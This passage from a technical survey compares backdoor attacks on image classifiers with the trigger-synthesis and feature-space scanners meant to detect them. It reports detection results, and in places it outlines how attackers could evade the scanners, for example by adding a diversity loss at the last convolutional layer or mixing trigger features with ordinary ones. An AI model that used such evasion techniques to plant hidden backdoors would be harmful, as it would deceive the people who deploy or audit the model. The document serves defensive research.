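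However, Nguyen and Tran report this result for one dataset and one index. Removing the cross-trigger mode may also have changed the generator's output, for example by allowing bolder patterns that are easier to rebuild.

### Moving ISSBA's triggers between images

Li and colleagues tested ISSBA by adding the noise made for one test image to another. The classifier still returned the target label for 23.3% of ImageNet images and 98.1% of faces. Li and colleagues suggest that faces resemble one another enough for the trigger to generalise.

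Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their denoising attack. The table sets the swapping results beside those of Neural Cleanse:

| Attack and dataset | Success of triggers moved to another image | Result of Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Input-aware, CIFAR-10 | At most about 12% | Index below 2 |
| Input-aware without cross-trigger mode, CIFAR-10 | Nearly 100% | Index of 9.43 |
| ISSBA, ImageNet | 23.3% | Lower index than square triggers |
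| ISSBA, faces | 98.1% | Lower index than square triggers in one network, higher in another |
| Denoising, ImageNet | At most 0.24% | Lower index than a clean model |
| Denoising, faces | At most 1.52% | Flagged, but so was the clean model |

Non-reusability does not appear to be the whole explanation. On faces, ISSBA's noise for almost any one image would serve as a trigger for nearly all the others, which should have made the attack easy to detect. Yet in the 18-layer network it had a lower index than either square.

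The trigger's faintness and spread could explain this. Neural Cleanse measures a trigger by the sum of its mask, and every pixel the trigger changes adds to the sum. The visible square in Li and colleagues' experiments is 20×20 pixels, so its mask sums to 400. ISSBA's noise covers the whole image, and the signal-to-noise ratio Li and colleagues report for faces corresponds to a typical change of about 9 out of 255 per pixel. The stamping formula changes a pixel by m·(t − x), and t − x can't exceed 255, so a change of 9 needs a mask value of at least 9/255, or about 0.035. Across the 50,176 pixels of a 224×224 image, that adds up to roughly 1,800, more than four times the sum for the square.

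A barely visible trigger may therefore count as large. If ordinary labels need masks of similar size, Neural Cleanse could find ISSBA's shared noise on faces and still not flag the target label. The stamping formula also fits this noise poorly, because the formula changes each pixel by an amount that depends on the photograph, while the noise in the swapping test stayed the same.

Triggers that spread across an image are also a problem for SentiNet, because it pastes pixels rather than the difference that the attacker added to them. To move noise that covers a whole face, it would have to paste the whole face, which would hide the image underneath. ISSBA's triggers on faces could therefore defeat SentiNet even though they are almost fully reusable.

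Still, spreading a trigger over the image does not always hide it from a heat map. Li and colleagues adapted an attack whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, and found that Grad-CAM consistently identified this trigger. Zhang and colleagues also found that two older attacks, with blended or striped triggers, produced heat maps clearly different from those of clean images. These judgements are again based on a few pictures, but they suggest that ISSBA escapes Grad-CAM through a combination of properties, including but not limited to spread.

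To separate the causes, researchers would have to train models whose triggers are equally faint and spread out but differ in how well they transfer from one image to another. They could add a cross-trigger mode to an attack like ISSBA and run the defences on models trained with and without it.

### A white square that works only in the rain

Backdoors with fixed triggers can also evade trigger synthesis. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses a small white square in a fixed position as the trigger. The square activates the backdoor only if the image also has a particular feature unrelated to its class, such as rain in a picture of a traffic sign or glasses on a face. The backdoor is called "horizontal" because such features occur across all classes. In an 18-layer traffic-sign network, the square worked on 99.2% of rainy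 images and only 0.6% of others.

Neural Cleanse missed all of these models. Ma and colleagues trained five models for each combination of task and attacker, and ran Neural Cleanse 20 times on each model. The average anomaly index was between 1.55 and 1.72, and the rebuilt patterns did not resemble the square in appearance or position.

Trigger synthesis assumes that the trigger works on nearly every image. An attack that uses a fixed square but works only in rain breaks that assumption. The square does nothing on a dry road, so adding it does not help the search on most of the defender's images. A defender who used only rainy images might well find it. Wang and colleagues recovered a trigger tied to one digit by searching each class separately, but in that case the defender knows the classes. Rain is one of many features an attacker could choose, and the defender has no list of them.

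Februus also failed to stop the attack, which still succeeded between 85.4% and 99.8% of the time after Februus had removed and repainted the most influential region of each image. Ma and colleagues found that Grad-CAM produced similar heat maps for an image with and without the square. They suggest that the backdoor is entangled with the unrelated feature.

This result also makes it less likely that Februus could remove a compact sample-specific trigger. When the classifier has to combine the trigger with something else in the picture, the heat map may no longer single out the trigger. Nguyen and Tran explained the scattered heat map of their input-aware attack in the same way. If they are right, tying a trigger to its image can hide it from the heat map as well as stop it from transferring.

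### Triggers that must be almost exact

Neural Cleanse can succeed with an imperfect copy of the trigger because an ordinary backdoor also responds to such copies. An attacker can train the model to respond to fewer of them.

*BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) poisons the training data with two kinds of images. Half carry the full trigger and the target label. The rest carry the trigger with a random 20% missing and keep their correct labels, so the classifier learns to ignore incomplete triggers.

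The main tests of this attack used a fixed 6×6 patch of random pixels. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded on 99.98% of images, and the model was as accurate as a clean one. Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index below 2 on all three datasets, and for CIFAR-10 it rebuilt patterns much like those it found in clean models. ABS, which scans for suspicious neurons, detected the ordinary patch but missed the stricter version.

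Qiu and colleagues ran SentiNet in full, and it too could no longer separate triggered images from clean ones. They suggest this is because Grad-CAM often captures only part of the patch, which is not enough to activate the stricter backdoor.

To compare attacks, they measure what they call exclusivity:

1 − (d/D)^k

Here d is the largest alteration of the trigger that still activates the backdoor, D is the largest alteration possible, and k depends on the number of pixels in the trigger and the range of their values. An exclusivity of 0% means the trigger still works after the largest alteration tested, and values near 100% mean only the exact trigger works. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary patch scored 0% and the stricter version 84.6%.

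The scale exaggerates the difference, because the exponent k turns small changes in d into large changes in the score. The stricter trigger still worked after alterations about 86% as large as those the ordinary trigger could tolerate. But d measures only the most extreme alteration a trigger can tolerate, and a defence depends more on whether typical imperfect copies of the trigger work.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues use a similar method in *Gradient Shaping* (2024) and explain why it hampers the search. They add random noise to the trigger in some images and leave those images correctly labelled. They need only about one such image for every ten ordinary triggered images.

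Gradient descent moves downhill in small steps, so it tends to find wide valleys. The valley around a trigger is wide if many variants of the trigger work, and a search from a random starting point then has a good chance of entering it. If only near-exact copies work, the valley is narrow and steep, so large steps jump across it, while small ones make slow progress and are more likely to end in another valley. Zhu and colleagues prove, for a simplified, one-dimensional version of the problem, that the chance of finding the trigger rises with the width of its valley.

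They measured this width in ten existing attacks on CIFAR-10 as the average size of the smallest change to the trigger that stops it from working. Width accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well Neural Cleanse detected the attacks (r² = 0.60). Ten attacks are few, and they differ in many other ways, so the direct test is more informative. Zhu and colleagues added noisy copies to an ordinary patch attack on CIFAR-10 and ran four scanners:

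| Scanner | Ordinary patch | Patch with gradient shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 79.9% | 54.7% |
| TABOR | 84.0% | 56.1% |
| K-arm | 85.3% | 60.1% |
| Search without a mask (Tao and colleagues) | 91.8% | 80.2% |

The figures are the probability that a scanner rates a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Neural Cleanse fell almost to 50%. Using much smaller steps did not help, as it still scored around 55% at the smallest step size Zhu and colleagues tried. The search without a mask did much better, which suggests that part of the drop depends on how a scanner sets up its search.

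In both of these attacks, a small change that works on every image still exists, but gradient descent fails to find it. With the white square in the rain, or with non-reusable triggers, such a change may not exist. The anomaly index can be low in either case, so the defender cannot tell from it which problem they have.

### Are sample-specific triggers also strict?

A sample-specific attack might evade synthesis simply because its triggers have to be exact. Qiu and colleagues measured the exclusivity of ISSBA and the input-aware attack before making either stricter:

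| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| Blended picture | 1.0% | 3.9% | 29.3% |
| Input-aware | 6.2% | 14.8% | 38.2% |
| ISSBA | 22.0% | 23.3% | 43.0% |

Qiu and colleagues attribute ISSBA's higher scores both to its faint trigger, which leaves little room for alteration, and to its sample-specificity. The input-aware attack scores only slightly higher than a patch. When Nguyen and Tran smoothed CIFAR-10 images enough to cut accuracy on clean images from 94.65% to 35.24%, the input-aware attack still succeeded 99.67% of the time.

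The input-aware attack's triggers still work after a lot of damage but fail on images other than the ones they were made for. Strictness is therefore a poor explanation for why this attack evades the defences, and non-reusability is a more likely one. For ISSBA, all the explanations remain possible.

Trigger synthesis had a surprising success in the same experiments. The repair method MOTH synthesises triggers that make the model mistake images of one class for another, then trains the model to resist them. On CIFAR-10, Qiu and colleagues found that it reduced the success rate of the input-aware attack from 99.9% to 9.8%, and that of ISSBA from 99.0% to 1.2%. It did worse against the ordinary patch, which still worked 32.5% of the time.

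MOTH's repair lowered accuracy by about one percentage point for the input-aware model, but by more than 13 for ISSBA. On traffic signs, both attacks still succeeded more than half the time. MOTH may have weakened the backdoors indirectly, by training the model to resist many synthesised changes, without rebuilding anything like the attacker's triggers. Even so, a defence that searches for shared triggers removed most of the effect of two sample-specific attacks. When Qiu and colleagues made the attacks stricter, the attacks' success rates after the CIFAR-10 repair rose to between 88% and 99%.

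Some models with sample-specific triggers may also respond to a shared trigger that the attacker never intended. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for triggers using only a model's outputs. The defender chooses a general type of trigger, such as a patch, a blend, a photo filter or a warp. The method then repeatedly alters a candidate of that type, keeping changes that make it work on more images in a small clean batch. Early in the search, it sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck.

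Popovic and colleagues report that their method detects warps and learned invisible triggers as well as patches. It scores each candidate trigger by its success across the batch, so it can succeed only if the model responds to one trigger on many images. That is expected for WaNet, which applies the same warp to every image. For attacks in which a network generates a separate trigger for each image, the result suggests that the backdoored model sometimes responds to other triggers too. Without a cross-trigger mode, an attack does not train the classifier to ignore a trigger shared across images.

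A defender can also look for a backdoor without rebuilding its trigger. MM-BD does this by analysing statistics of the model. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that MM-BD identified 88% of input-aware models and 98% of WaNet models on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the data, and that an improved version identified 96% of each. Both versions generally did worse at the lower poisoning rates in the paper's main experiments. An attack may therefore be detectable in one test but not in another because the poisoning rates differ, even when its triggers are the same.

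### Why the defender can't search one image at a time

Searching for a trigger on each image separately does not solve the problem, because this search also finds adversarial perturbations in clean models. Nguyen and Tran point out that their triggers are hard to tell apart from these perturbations. The difficulty comes from the sizes of the two kinds of change.

Let s(x, c) be the size of the smallest change that makes a model give image x the label c, and let S(X, c) be the size of the smallest single change that does this for every image in a set X. A change that works on the whole set also works on each of its members, so S(X, c) is at least as large as any s(x, c). Adding images to X cannot make S(X, c) smaller.

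As the defender adds images, S(X, c) usually grows a lot in a clean model, but a universal trigger keeps it at or below the trigger's size.

Suppose an adversarial perturbation of size 3 is enough to move any single image to any label, and the attacker's trigger has size 12. With a hundred images, the smallest change that works on all of them might be 60 for an ordinary label and at most 12 for the backdoored one. With a single image, it is 3 for both, so the search would return the adversarial perturbation instead of the larger trigger.

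Backdoors differed from the ordinary fragility of neural networks because their triggers worked across images. Testing a synthesised pattern on other images would rule out most adversarial perturbations, but it would also rule out a trigger that works on only one image.

Comparing the average of s(x, c) between labels might still help if the triggers are very faint. LIRA changes each pixel by at most about 1.3 on a scale of 0 to 255, less than many adversarial perturbations, so images may be unusually close to the target label in a LIRA model. The comparison would not work for the input-aware attack, whose patterns are plainly visible.

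Ordinary fragility in a model can also mislead a search over many images. Zhu and colleagues took the patterns that scanners had reconstructed from models backdoored with gradient shaping and tested them on a clean model for the same task. The patterns worked almost as often on the clean model as on the backdoored ones, so the scanners had probably found natural weaknesses and missed the backdoor.

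### Which defence needs which property

SentiNet needs the trigger to be local at one step and universal at another. Februus needs only a local trigger, and Guo and colleagues put the largest it can handle at about a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image or half of a face. Ma and colleagues add that Februus works best when the trigger doesn't overlap with the important features of the image.

None of the automated steps in the table needs the trigger to be visible to people. But an attacker who makes a trigger fainter often has to spread it over more pixels to keep it working, and then it is neither small nor local. "Universal" here means that the trigger works on images other than its own, and "tolerant" means that imperfect copies still work. Grad-CAM also needs the model's heat map to show what the model relies on, a requirement that the table leaves out and that blinding attacks deliberately violate.

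| Defence step | Small | Local | Universal | Visible | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse: finding one change for all images | Helps | – | Needed | – | Needed |
| Neural Cleanse: comparing mask sizes between labels | Needed | – | – | – | – |
| SentiNet: locating the trigger with Grad-CAM | – | Needed | – | – | – |
| SentiNet: pasting the region on other images | Helps | Needed | Needed | – | Needed if the cut-out is incomplete |
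| Februus: removing and repainting the region | Helps | Needed | – | – | – |
| NeuronInspect: checking that heat maps stay the same across images | – | – | Needed | – | – |
| A person inspecting the images | – | – | – | Needed | – |

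## Searching for the trigger in the network's internal features

A backdoored classifier can label images of a dog and a truck "airplane" even when each image carries a different trigger. If the network turns both triggers into the same internal signal, a defender can search for that signal instead of a shared pixel pattern.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, built a scanner called FeatureRE on this idea. (This Wang is not the one who led the work on Neural Cleanse.)

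### Different triggers, one signal

Suppose that a late layer of the network has only three neurons. One responds to fur, one to wheels, and one to the backdoor:

| Image | Fur | Wheels | Backdoor signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Dog with its own trigger | 2.8 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Truck | 0 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Truck with its own trigger | 0.2 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Truck with the dog's trigger | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.3 |

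The classifier returns "airplane" whenever the third value is near 5, whatever the other two are. On a three-dimensional plot with the third value as the height, the two successful attacks lie close to the plane at height 5, and the other images lie near the floor. In a layer with thousands of neurons, this plane becomes a hyperplane.

The last row shows why this could work even for non-reusable triggers. The earlier layers raise the signal only when a trigger fits its image, so the dog's trigger has no effect on the truck, but every trigger that fits its image raises the same signal.

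FeatureRE describes the hyperplane with a mask m and a pattern t, which now apply to neurons instead of pixels. If a is the list of values in the layer, the hyperplane is

H = {a : m·a = m·t}

In the example, m is 1 for the third neuron and 0 for the others, and t is 5 at the third neuron. If the mask selects several neurons, it fixes several values, so H is strictly speaking an intersection of hyperplanes. Wang and colleagues call H a hyperplane in both cases.

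Wang and colleagues argue that every successful backdoor produces such a hyperplane. A trigger has to override whatever else is in the picture, so the features that represent the trigger must work independently of those that represent the content. They call the two groups orthogonal.

To check this, they backdoored 18-layer networks with six attacks, including the input-aware one, and plotted the features of clean and triggered images. Two axes showed the main ways in which clean images differ, and the third showed the activity of the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor. Most triggered images had similar values on the third axis. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose those neurons for their response to the trigger, so triggered images were likely to stand out.

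*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, a later paper by a different team, gives some independent support. The team found the neurons that respond to a trigger, added random noise to their inputs, and measured how well a straight line predicted the change in their outputs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the input-aware attack scored 0.99, the same as an ordinary patch. WaNet scored 0.82 and a clean model 0.47. So the network seems to process input-aware triggers in much the same simple way as it processes a patch, even though their pixels vary.

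### How FeatureRE searches

FeatureRE cuts the classifier f in two at the last convolutional layer. The first part, h, turns an image into features, and the second part, r, turns features into a label, so f(x) = r(h(x)). To test a label c, FeatureRE looks for a mask and pattern that minimise

loss(r((1 − m)·h(x) + m·t), c)

This applies Neural Cleanse's stamping formula to features instead of pixels. It overwrites the mask-selected features of a clean image and measures how far the rest of the network is from returning c.

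Pixel values must lie between 0 and 255, but features have no such limits, so an unrestricted search for t could set the neurons for wings to values that no image would produce. FeatureRE therefore computes t from altered images. A U-Net, a network that takes an image and returns another of the same size, turns each clean image x into an altered image U(x), and t is the average of the features h(U(x)). The U-Net receives each image as input, so it can change each one differently, as the attacker's generator does.

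The search for one label then runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images, alter each one with the U-Net, and average the selected features to get t.
2. Write t into the features of the clean images, measure the error for label c, and adjust the U-Net to reduce it.
3. Measure the error again and adjust the mask to reduce it.
4. Repeat for up to 400 rounds, then write the final t into the features of clean images and count how many receive the label c.

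If the count exceeds 80%, FeatureRE flags c as a target label. It runs this search for pairs of true and target labels, and uses the K-arm method to spend most of its time on the promising pairs.

Three limits constrain the search, and FeatureRE adds a penalty whenever the search exceeds one of them:

- **Input change.** The mean squared difference between U(x) and x should be at most 0.15, so that the altered image still resembles the original.
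- **Spread.** The standard deviation of the selected features across altered images should be at most 0.25, so that the images all lie close to one hyperplane.
- **Mask size.** The mask should select at most 5% of the layer's features.

In the three-neuron example, the two successful triggers give signals of 5.1 and 4.9. Their average is 5.0 and their standard deviation is 0.1, so they satisfy the limit on spread.

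That limit addresses the problem with searching one image at a time, where separate adversarial perturbations can make the network label both the dog and the truck "airplane" through different features. In FeatureRE, the pixel changes can differ between images, but they must produce nearly the same values in the selected neurons.

This doesn't exclude every false solution. A clean classifier has neurons that respond to real airplanes, and the U-Net might learn to activate them equally strongly on every photograph. The limit on input change would not prevent this, because much smaller changes than it allows are often enough to fool an undefended classifier. FeatureRE measures the change after rescaling the pixels, and on CIFAR-10 a value of 0.15 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255.

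Telling backdoored models from clean ones therefore depends mostly on the other two limits. Even with the limit on its size, the mask can select about 410 of the 8,192 features in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network. Wang and colleagues also use a check from earlier work to distinguish planted backdoors from universal adversarial perturbations.

### Results on input-aware and ISSBA models

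Wang and colleagues compared FeatureRE with four older scanners on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they used 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, and gave the defender ten clean images per class. The table shows the share of the 40 models that each scanner classified correctly:

| Scanner | Photo filter | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 83% | 78% | 58% |
| DeepInspect | 60% | 73% | 55% |
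| TABOR | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| K-arm | 50% | 73% | 55% |
| FeatureRE | 93% | 93% | 95% |

Against the input-aware attack, the older scanners were hardly more useful than labelling every model clean, which would score 50%. Of the 20 models backdoored with this attack, ABS caught three, DeepInspect four and K-arm two. FeatureRE caught 19 and wrongly flagged one clean model. The older scanners were working properly, since ABS and DeepInspect scored 95% on an ordinary patch trigger and K-arm scored 100%.

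To test FeatureRE against ISSBA, Wang and colleagues trained five backdoored and five clean models on 200 classes of ImageNet. FeatureRE detected four of the five backdoored models and flagged none of the clean ones.

These samples are small. At 95% confidence, catching 19 of 20 models is compatible with a true detection rate from about 75% to nearly 100%. Catching four of five is compatible with a rate from about 28% to 99%, so the ISSBA result shows only that FeatureRE can detect the attack, not how reliably. The input-aware result has more support, because FeatureRE also found all five input-aware models in a test with larger photographs, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 90% and 95% across five types of network.

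Wang and colleagues then tried cutting the network at earlier layers. Moving the cut from the last convolutional layer to the ninth lowered accuracy from 95% to 85% on input-aware models and from 98% to 88% on models with an ordinary patch trigger. Since both fell equally, the earlier layers may simply be harder to search. A larger drop on input-aware models would have been better evidence that the network takes several layers to turn different triggers into one signal.

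The repair experiment is better evidence that FeatureRE finds the right neurons. It reverses the sign of every feature the mask selects and leaves the rest of the network alone. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of the input-aware attack from 92.4% to 0.4%, while benign accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, so the attacker's own triggers must have depended on the selected features.

### Older scanners on the same attack

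Other teams have mostly confirmed that pixel-based scanners miss the input-aware attack. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran Neural Cleanse and TABOR on 60 CIFAR-10 models of three network types, all backdoored with this attack, and neither scanner flagged any. *Universal Soldier* (2023) also reports that neither works on this attack, even when the search starts from a trigger as large as the whole image.

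*Universal Soldier* attributes the failure to the optimisation. It argues that methods like Neural Cleanse mainly adjust the mask and do too little to optimise the pattern, and that a search from a random start has difficulty reaching subtle patterns that depend on the image. This can't be the whole explanation, because the search by Tao and colleagues has no mask and also missed an input-aware model on CIFAR-10 when Zhang and colleagues tested it.

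On traffic signs, however, Zhang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse, ABS and the search without a mask all detected the input-aware model. Neural Cleanse gave it an anomaly index of 4.04, whereas Nguyen and Tran had reported an index below 2 for their own traffic-sign model.

The model that Zhang and colleagues trained had a lower attack success rate than the original (92.2% against 99.8%) and a lower benign accuracy (93.7% against 99.3%). If its triggers also transferred more easily from one image to another, that would explain why the scanners detected it, since Neural Cleanse easily detects a version of this attack with reusable triggers. Zhang and colleagues also found that Neural Cleanse flagged LIRA on both datasets, with indices of 2.85 and 3.25. LIRA never trains the classifier to reject a trigger made for another image. These results come from single models, but they fit the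 view that the input-aware attack evades a search for shared pixels because its triggers are not reusable.

### UNICORN: one pattern in a transformed image

The U-Net in FeatureRE can change an image in any way that stays within the limits. A second scanner from the same team, which Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, presented a year later, also tries to work out what kind of change the attacker made. It describes a triggered image as

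x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

The function φ converts the image into another representation, the attacker stamps a pattern on that representation, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back into pixels. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary stamping formula.

Suppose φ separates a photograph's overall tint from everything else. An attacker who gives every photograph the same sepia tint changes each pixel by a different amount, so no single mask and pattern of pixels can describe the trigger. In φ's output, the tint always sets the same feature to the same value, so one mask and pattern are enough.

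The defender doesn't know which φ the attacker used, so UNICORN trains two U-Nets, one for φ and one for its inverse, while it searches for the mask and pattern. Converting an image and converting it back must return nearly the same image. The mask can cover about 10% of the new representation, and the triggered image must have a structural similarity of at least 0.85 to the original.

With this much freedom, the search could easily find a transformation that fools the model without using the backdoor. UNICORN tries to prevent this with what its authors call a disentanglement constraint. It requires the trigger's features to produce the target label even when they are combined with the features of a different image. If z is a clean image other than the one that carries the trigger, the search adds the penalty

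loss(r(m'·h(x') + (1 − m')·h(z)), c) + |m'|

where m' is a second mask that selects up to 10% of the features. In the three-neuron example, UNICORN would take the backdoor signal from the triggered dog and the values for fur and wheels from the clean truck. If the last layers still return "airplane", the penalty is small. This is a transplant test like SentiNet's, except that it moves features instead of pixels, so it doesn't require the trigger itself to work on the truck.

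In tests of eight attacks on one type of network, the constraint raised the rebuilt triggers' average success rate from 64.56% to 94.25% of images. It was not enough by itself, though. When Wang and colleagues added it to Neural Cleanse and tested the combination on a photo filter, the rebuilt trigger's success rate rose only from 63.6% to 70.4%, because Neural Cleanse still had no way to represent a filter.

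On an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network attacked with WaNet, the warping attack, UNICORN's rebuilt trigger worked on 99.95% of images, compared with 61.90% for Neural Cleanse. For an ordinary patch, which Neural Cleanse's formula fits, the figures were closer, at 99.61% and 92.40%.

A flexible search can also find triggers that fool a clean model, so Wang and colleagues tested detection separately. UNICORN flagged a model if the trigger it rebuilt worked more than 90% of the time. It flagged 18 of 20 WaNet models and one of 20 clean models, while Neural Cleanse flagged eight WaNet models and one clean model.

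The eight attacks in the main experiments were a patch, a blended picture, a striped pattern, three photo filters, WaNet, and an attack that reduces the number of colour levels in the image. Each applies one fixed procedure to every image. Neither the input-aware attack nor ISSBA was among them, so these results don't show that UNICORN can find a trigger that a network generates separately for each image.

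UNICORN's formula doesn't exclude such triggers. It uses the same mask and pattern for every image, but the second U-Net also receives the image's representation, so it could turn one fixed pattern into different pixel changes. Only an experiment could show whether the search finds such a solution.

### A re-test with more false alarms

Xu and colleagues ran that experiment as part of a comparison with their own scanner. They trained 20 input-aware and 20 clean CIFAR-10 models for each of three types of network. The table shows how many of each 20 models the two feature-based scanners flagged:

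| Scanner and models | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureRE, input-aware models | 15 | 8 | 14 |
| FeatureRE, clean models | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| UNICORN, input-aware models | 11 | 17 | 16 |
| UNICORN, clean models | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Across all three networks, FeatureRE caught 62% of the input-aware models and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. UNICORN caught 73% but wrongly flagged a third of the clean ones, which a defender screening downloaded models would have to throw away or investigate. Neural Cleanse and TABOR raised no false alarms but caught none of the input-aware models.

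FeatureRE's results here are much worse than the 19 out of 20 that its inventors reported. Different settings may explain part of the gap. In the original tests, raising the limit on input change from 0.05 to 0.35 increased the number of input-aware models that FeatureRE caught from 18 to 20, but also increased the false alarms from none to three. But Xu and colleagues found both more missed backdoors and more false alarms, which can't be explained by a change in settings that only reduces one kind of error while increasing the other.

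FeatureRE also did worse than Neural Cleanse on ordinary patches, flagging 46 of 60 patch models while Neural Cleanse flagged 56. Xu and colleagues suggest that a patch leaves a weaker trace in the late layers than the input-aware attack or WaNet does, and that feature-based scanners depend too much on strong traces. If so, the attack that is hardest to find by searching through pixels is relatively easy to spot inside the network, and a careful defender would run both kinds of scanner.

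Searching a network's internal features takes time. In its original tests, FeatureRE took about nine minutes for a CIFAR-10 model and two and a half hours for a 200-class ImageNet model. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

### Hiding the signal among ordinary features

An attacker who knows about FeatureRE can try to remove the hyperplane. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the attacker's loss for training the classifier. The term pushes the trigger's features to depend on the features of the rest of the image, so that the two groups are no longer orthogonal.

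| Attack | Benign accuracy | Attack success rate | FeatureRE's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 94.34% | 99.98% | 98% |
| Adaptive attack | 87.36% | 93.67% | 65% |

The attack largely worked. If FeatureRE still passed 19 of every 20 clean models, its 65% accuracy would mean it caught only about seven of every 20 backdoored ones. But the attack also lowered benign accuracy by seven percentage points, which a customer might well notice.

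Wang and colleagues conclude that this cost is unavoidable. They argue that a network that does not separate the trigger's features from ordinary ones will confuse the two, so either benign accuracy or the attack success rate must fall. If so, every successful backdoor would leave a hyperplane in the last convolutional layer that FeatureRE could find.

Their experiment can't establish this. It shows that one way of mixing the features is expensive, and another way might be cheaper.

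The argument also has a gap. A high attack success rate means that the classifier gives the target label to real triggered images, but FeatureRE needs the label to change when it writes the trigger's features into clean images. The resulting combinations of features may never occur in a real attack. A classifier could use different features to label the triggered dog and the triggered truck "airplane". If a mixture of those features produced some other label, neither benign accuracy nor the attack success rate would fall.

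Later experiments suggest that attackers can mix the features more cheaply. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang and colleagues measure the angle between the gradient for clean images and the gradient for triggered ones, which shows whether the two tasks pull the network's weights in related directions. They treat angles of about 70 degrees or more as orthogonal. On CIFAR-10, they found several attacks with smaller angles:

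| Attack | Angle | Benign accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 78.6° | 93.9% | 100% |
| Patch, trained to give the target label with low confidence | 66.4° | 93.9% | 100% |
| Patch that works only on images of one class | 50.3° | 93.8% | 96.3% |
| Composite attack | 43.0° | 92.5% | 94.4% |

The composite attack's trigger is a combination of ordinary features, such as two familiar objects in the same picture. The backdoored model's angle is almost the same as the 42.3 degrees that Zhang and colleagues measured for a clean model, yet its benign accuracy is only about one percentage point lower than the patch models'.

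This makes it doubtful that mixing the features must lower accuracy by seven points, but it does not show that these attacks evade FeatureRE. Zhang and colleagues did not test FeatureRE, and an angle between gradients over the whole network does not measure independence between features in one layer. The patch that works on only one class is also a more limited attack, and FeatureRE already searches each pair of true and target labels separately. Neural Cleanse and ABS still detected that patch, so a smaller angle does not hide a backdoor from every scanner.

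Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, challenged the related assumption that clean and triggered images form separate groups in feature space. They changed the poisoned data to weaken the link between the trigger and the target label, and varied the trigger from one training image to the next. In one version, the attacker cuts the trigger picture into 16 pieces, blends a random half of them into each poisoned image, and blends in the complete picture during the attack. This made the two groups much harder to separate while the attack success rate stayed high. Again, the result does not directly concern FeatureRE's hyperplane, since two groups can overlap in most features and still differ in a few.

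SSDT, an attack that Xu and colleagues tested, is closer to the sample-specific case. Its triggers vary with the image and work only on images from chosen classes. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 20 SSDT models. Xu and colleagues report that SSDT's features lie close to ordinary ones, which makes the attack hard to detect with scanners that rely on a clear difference between the two.

These experiments suggest that the claim of an unavoidable loss of accuracy is too strong, although none shows an attack that evades FeatureRE without such a loss. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews a large American research programme on backdoor detection, lists the underlying assumption as a limitation of trigger synthesis in general. The method assumes that the trigger is consistent and small in feature space, but a complex or adaptive trigger may be neither.

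The input-aware attack uses a diversity loss to make the triggers for the dog and the truck differ in their pixels, but nothing in its training makes their internal signals differ. An attacker could also apply this loss to the last convolutional layer. If the classifier remained accurate, the real triggers would exceed FeatureRE's limit on spread, and the search would have no common signal to find.

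## Synthesis from benign features, neuron noise and single images

A defender who cannot count on a common signal can still proceed by elimination, by working out which features the network needs for ordinary images and then testing what the remaining features can do. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, take this approach in a method called BTI-DBF. (This Xu is not the one who led the work on BAN, the scanner behind the re-test of FeatureRE and UNICORN.)

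### Finding the features that clean images need

BTI-DBF splits the classifier into the same two parts as FeatureRE, h (image to features) and r (features to label). Its first step searches for a mask m over the features that minimises

Σ [loss(r(m·h(x)), y) − loss(r((1 − m)·h(x)), y)]

where the sum runs over clean images x with true labels y. The first term is small when the selected features are enough to label the images correctly. The second is subtracted, so the search also favours masks that leave behind features from which the network gets the labels wrong.

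In the earlier three-neuron layer, with one neuron each for fur, wheels and the backdoor, a mask of (1, 1, 0) does well on both terms. The fur and wheel neurons are enough to tell the dog from the truck, while the backdoor neuron stays near zero for both, so it carries no information about either.

The second step trains a generator G, a U-Net that alters each image, to minimise

Σ [‖m·(h(G(x)) − h(x))‖ − ‖(1 − m)·(h(G(x)) − h(x))‖]

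with a limit on how far G(x) may be from x. The generator has to keep the selected features as they were and change the others as much as possible. For the dog, it must leave fur and wheels alone and push the third neuron far from its usual value. In a backdoored model, that should activate the backdoor.

Neither step uses a target label, so BTI-DBF runs once per model, whereas Wang and colleagues run UNICORN's search for every label. BTI-DBF took about a minute on a CIFAR-10 model, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time. Its second step also doesn't require the remaining features to take the same values in every image. If the dog's trigger raised the third neuron to 5 and the truck's raised it to 9, the difference would be a problem for FeatureRE, which limits the spread of these values, but not for BTI-DBF.

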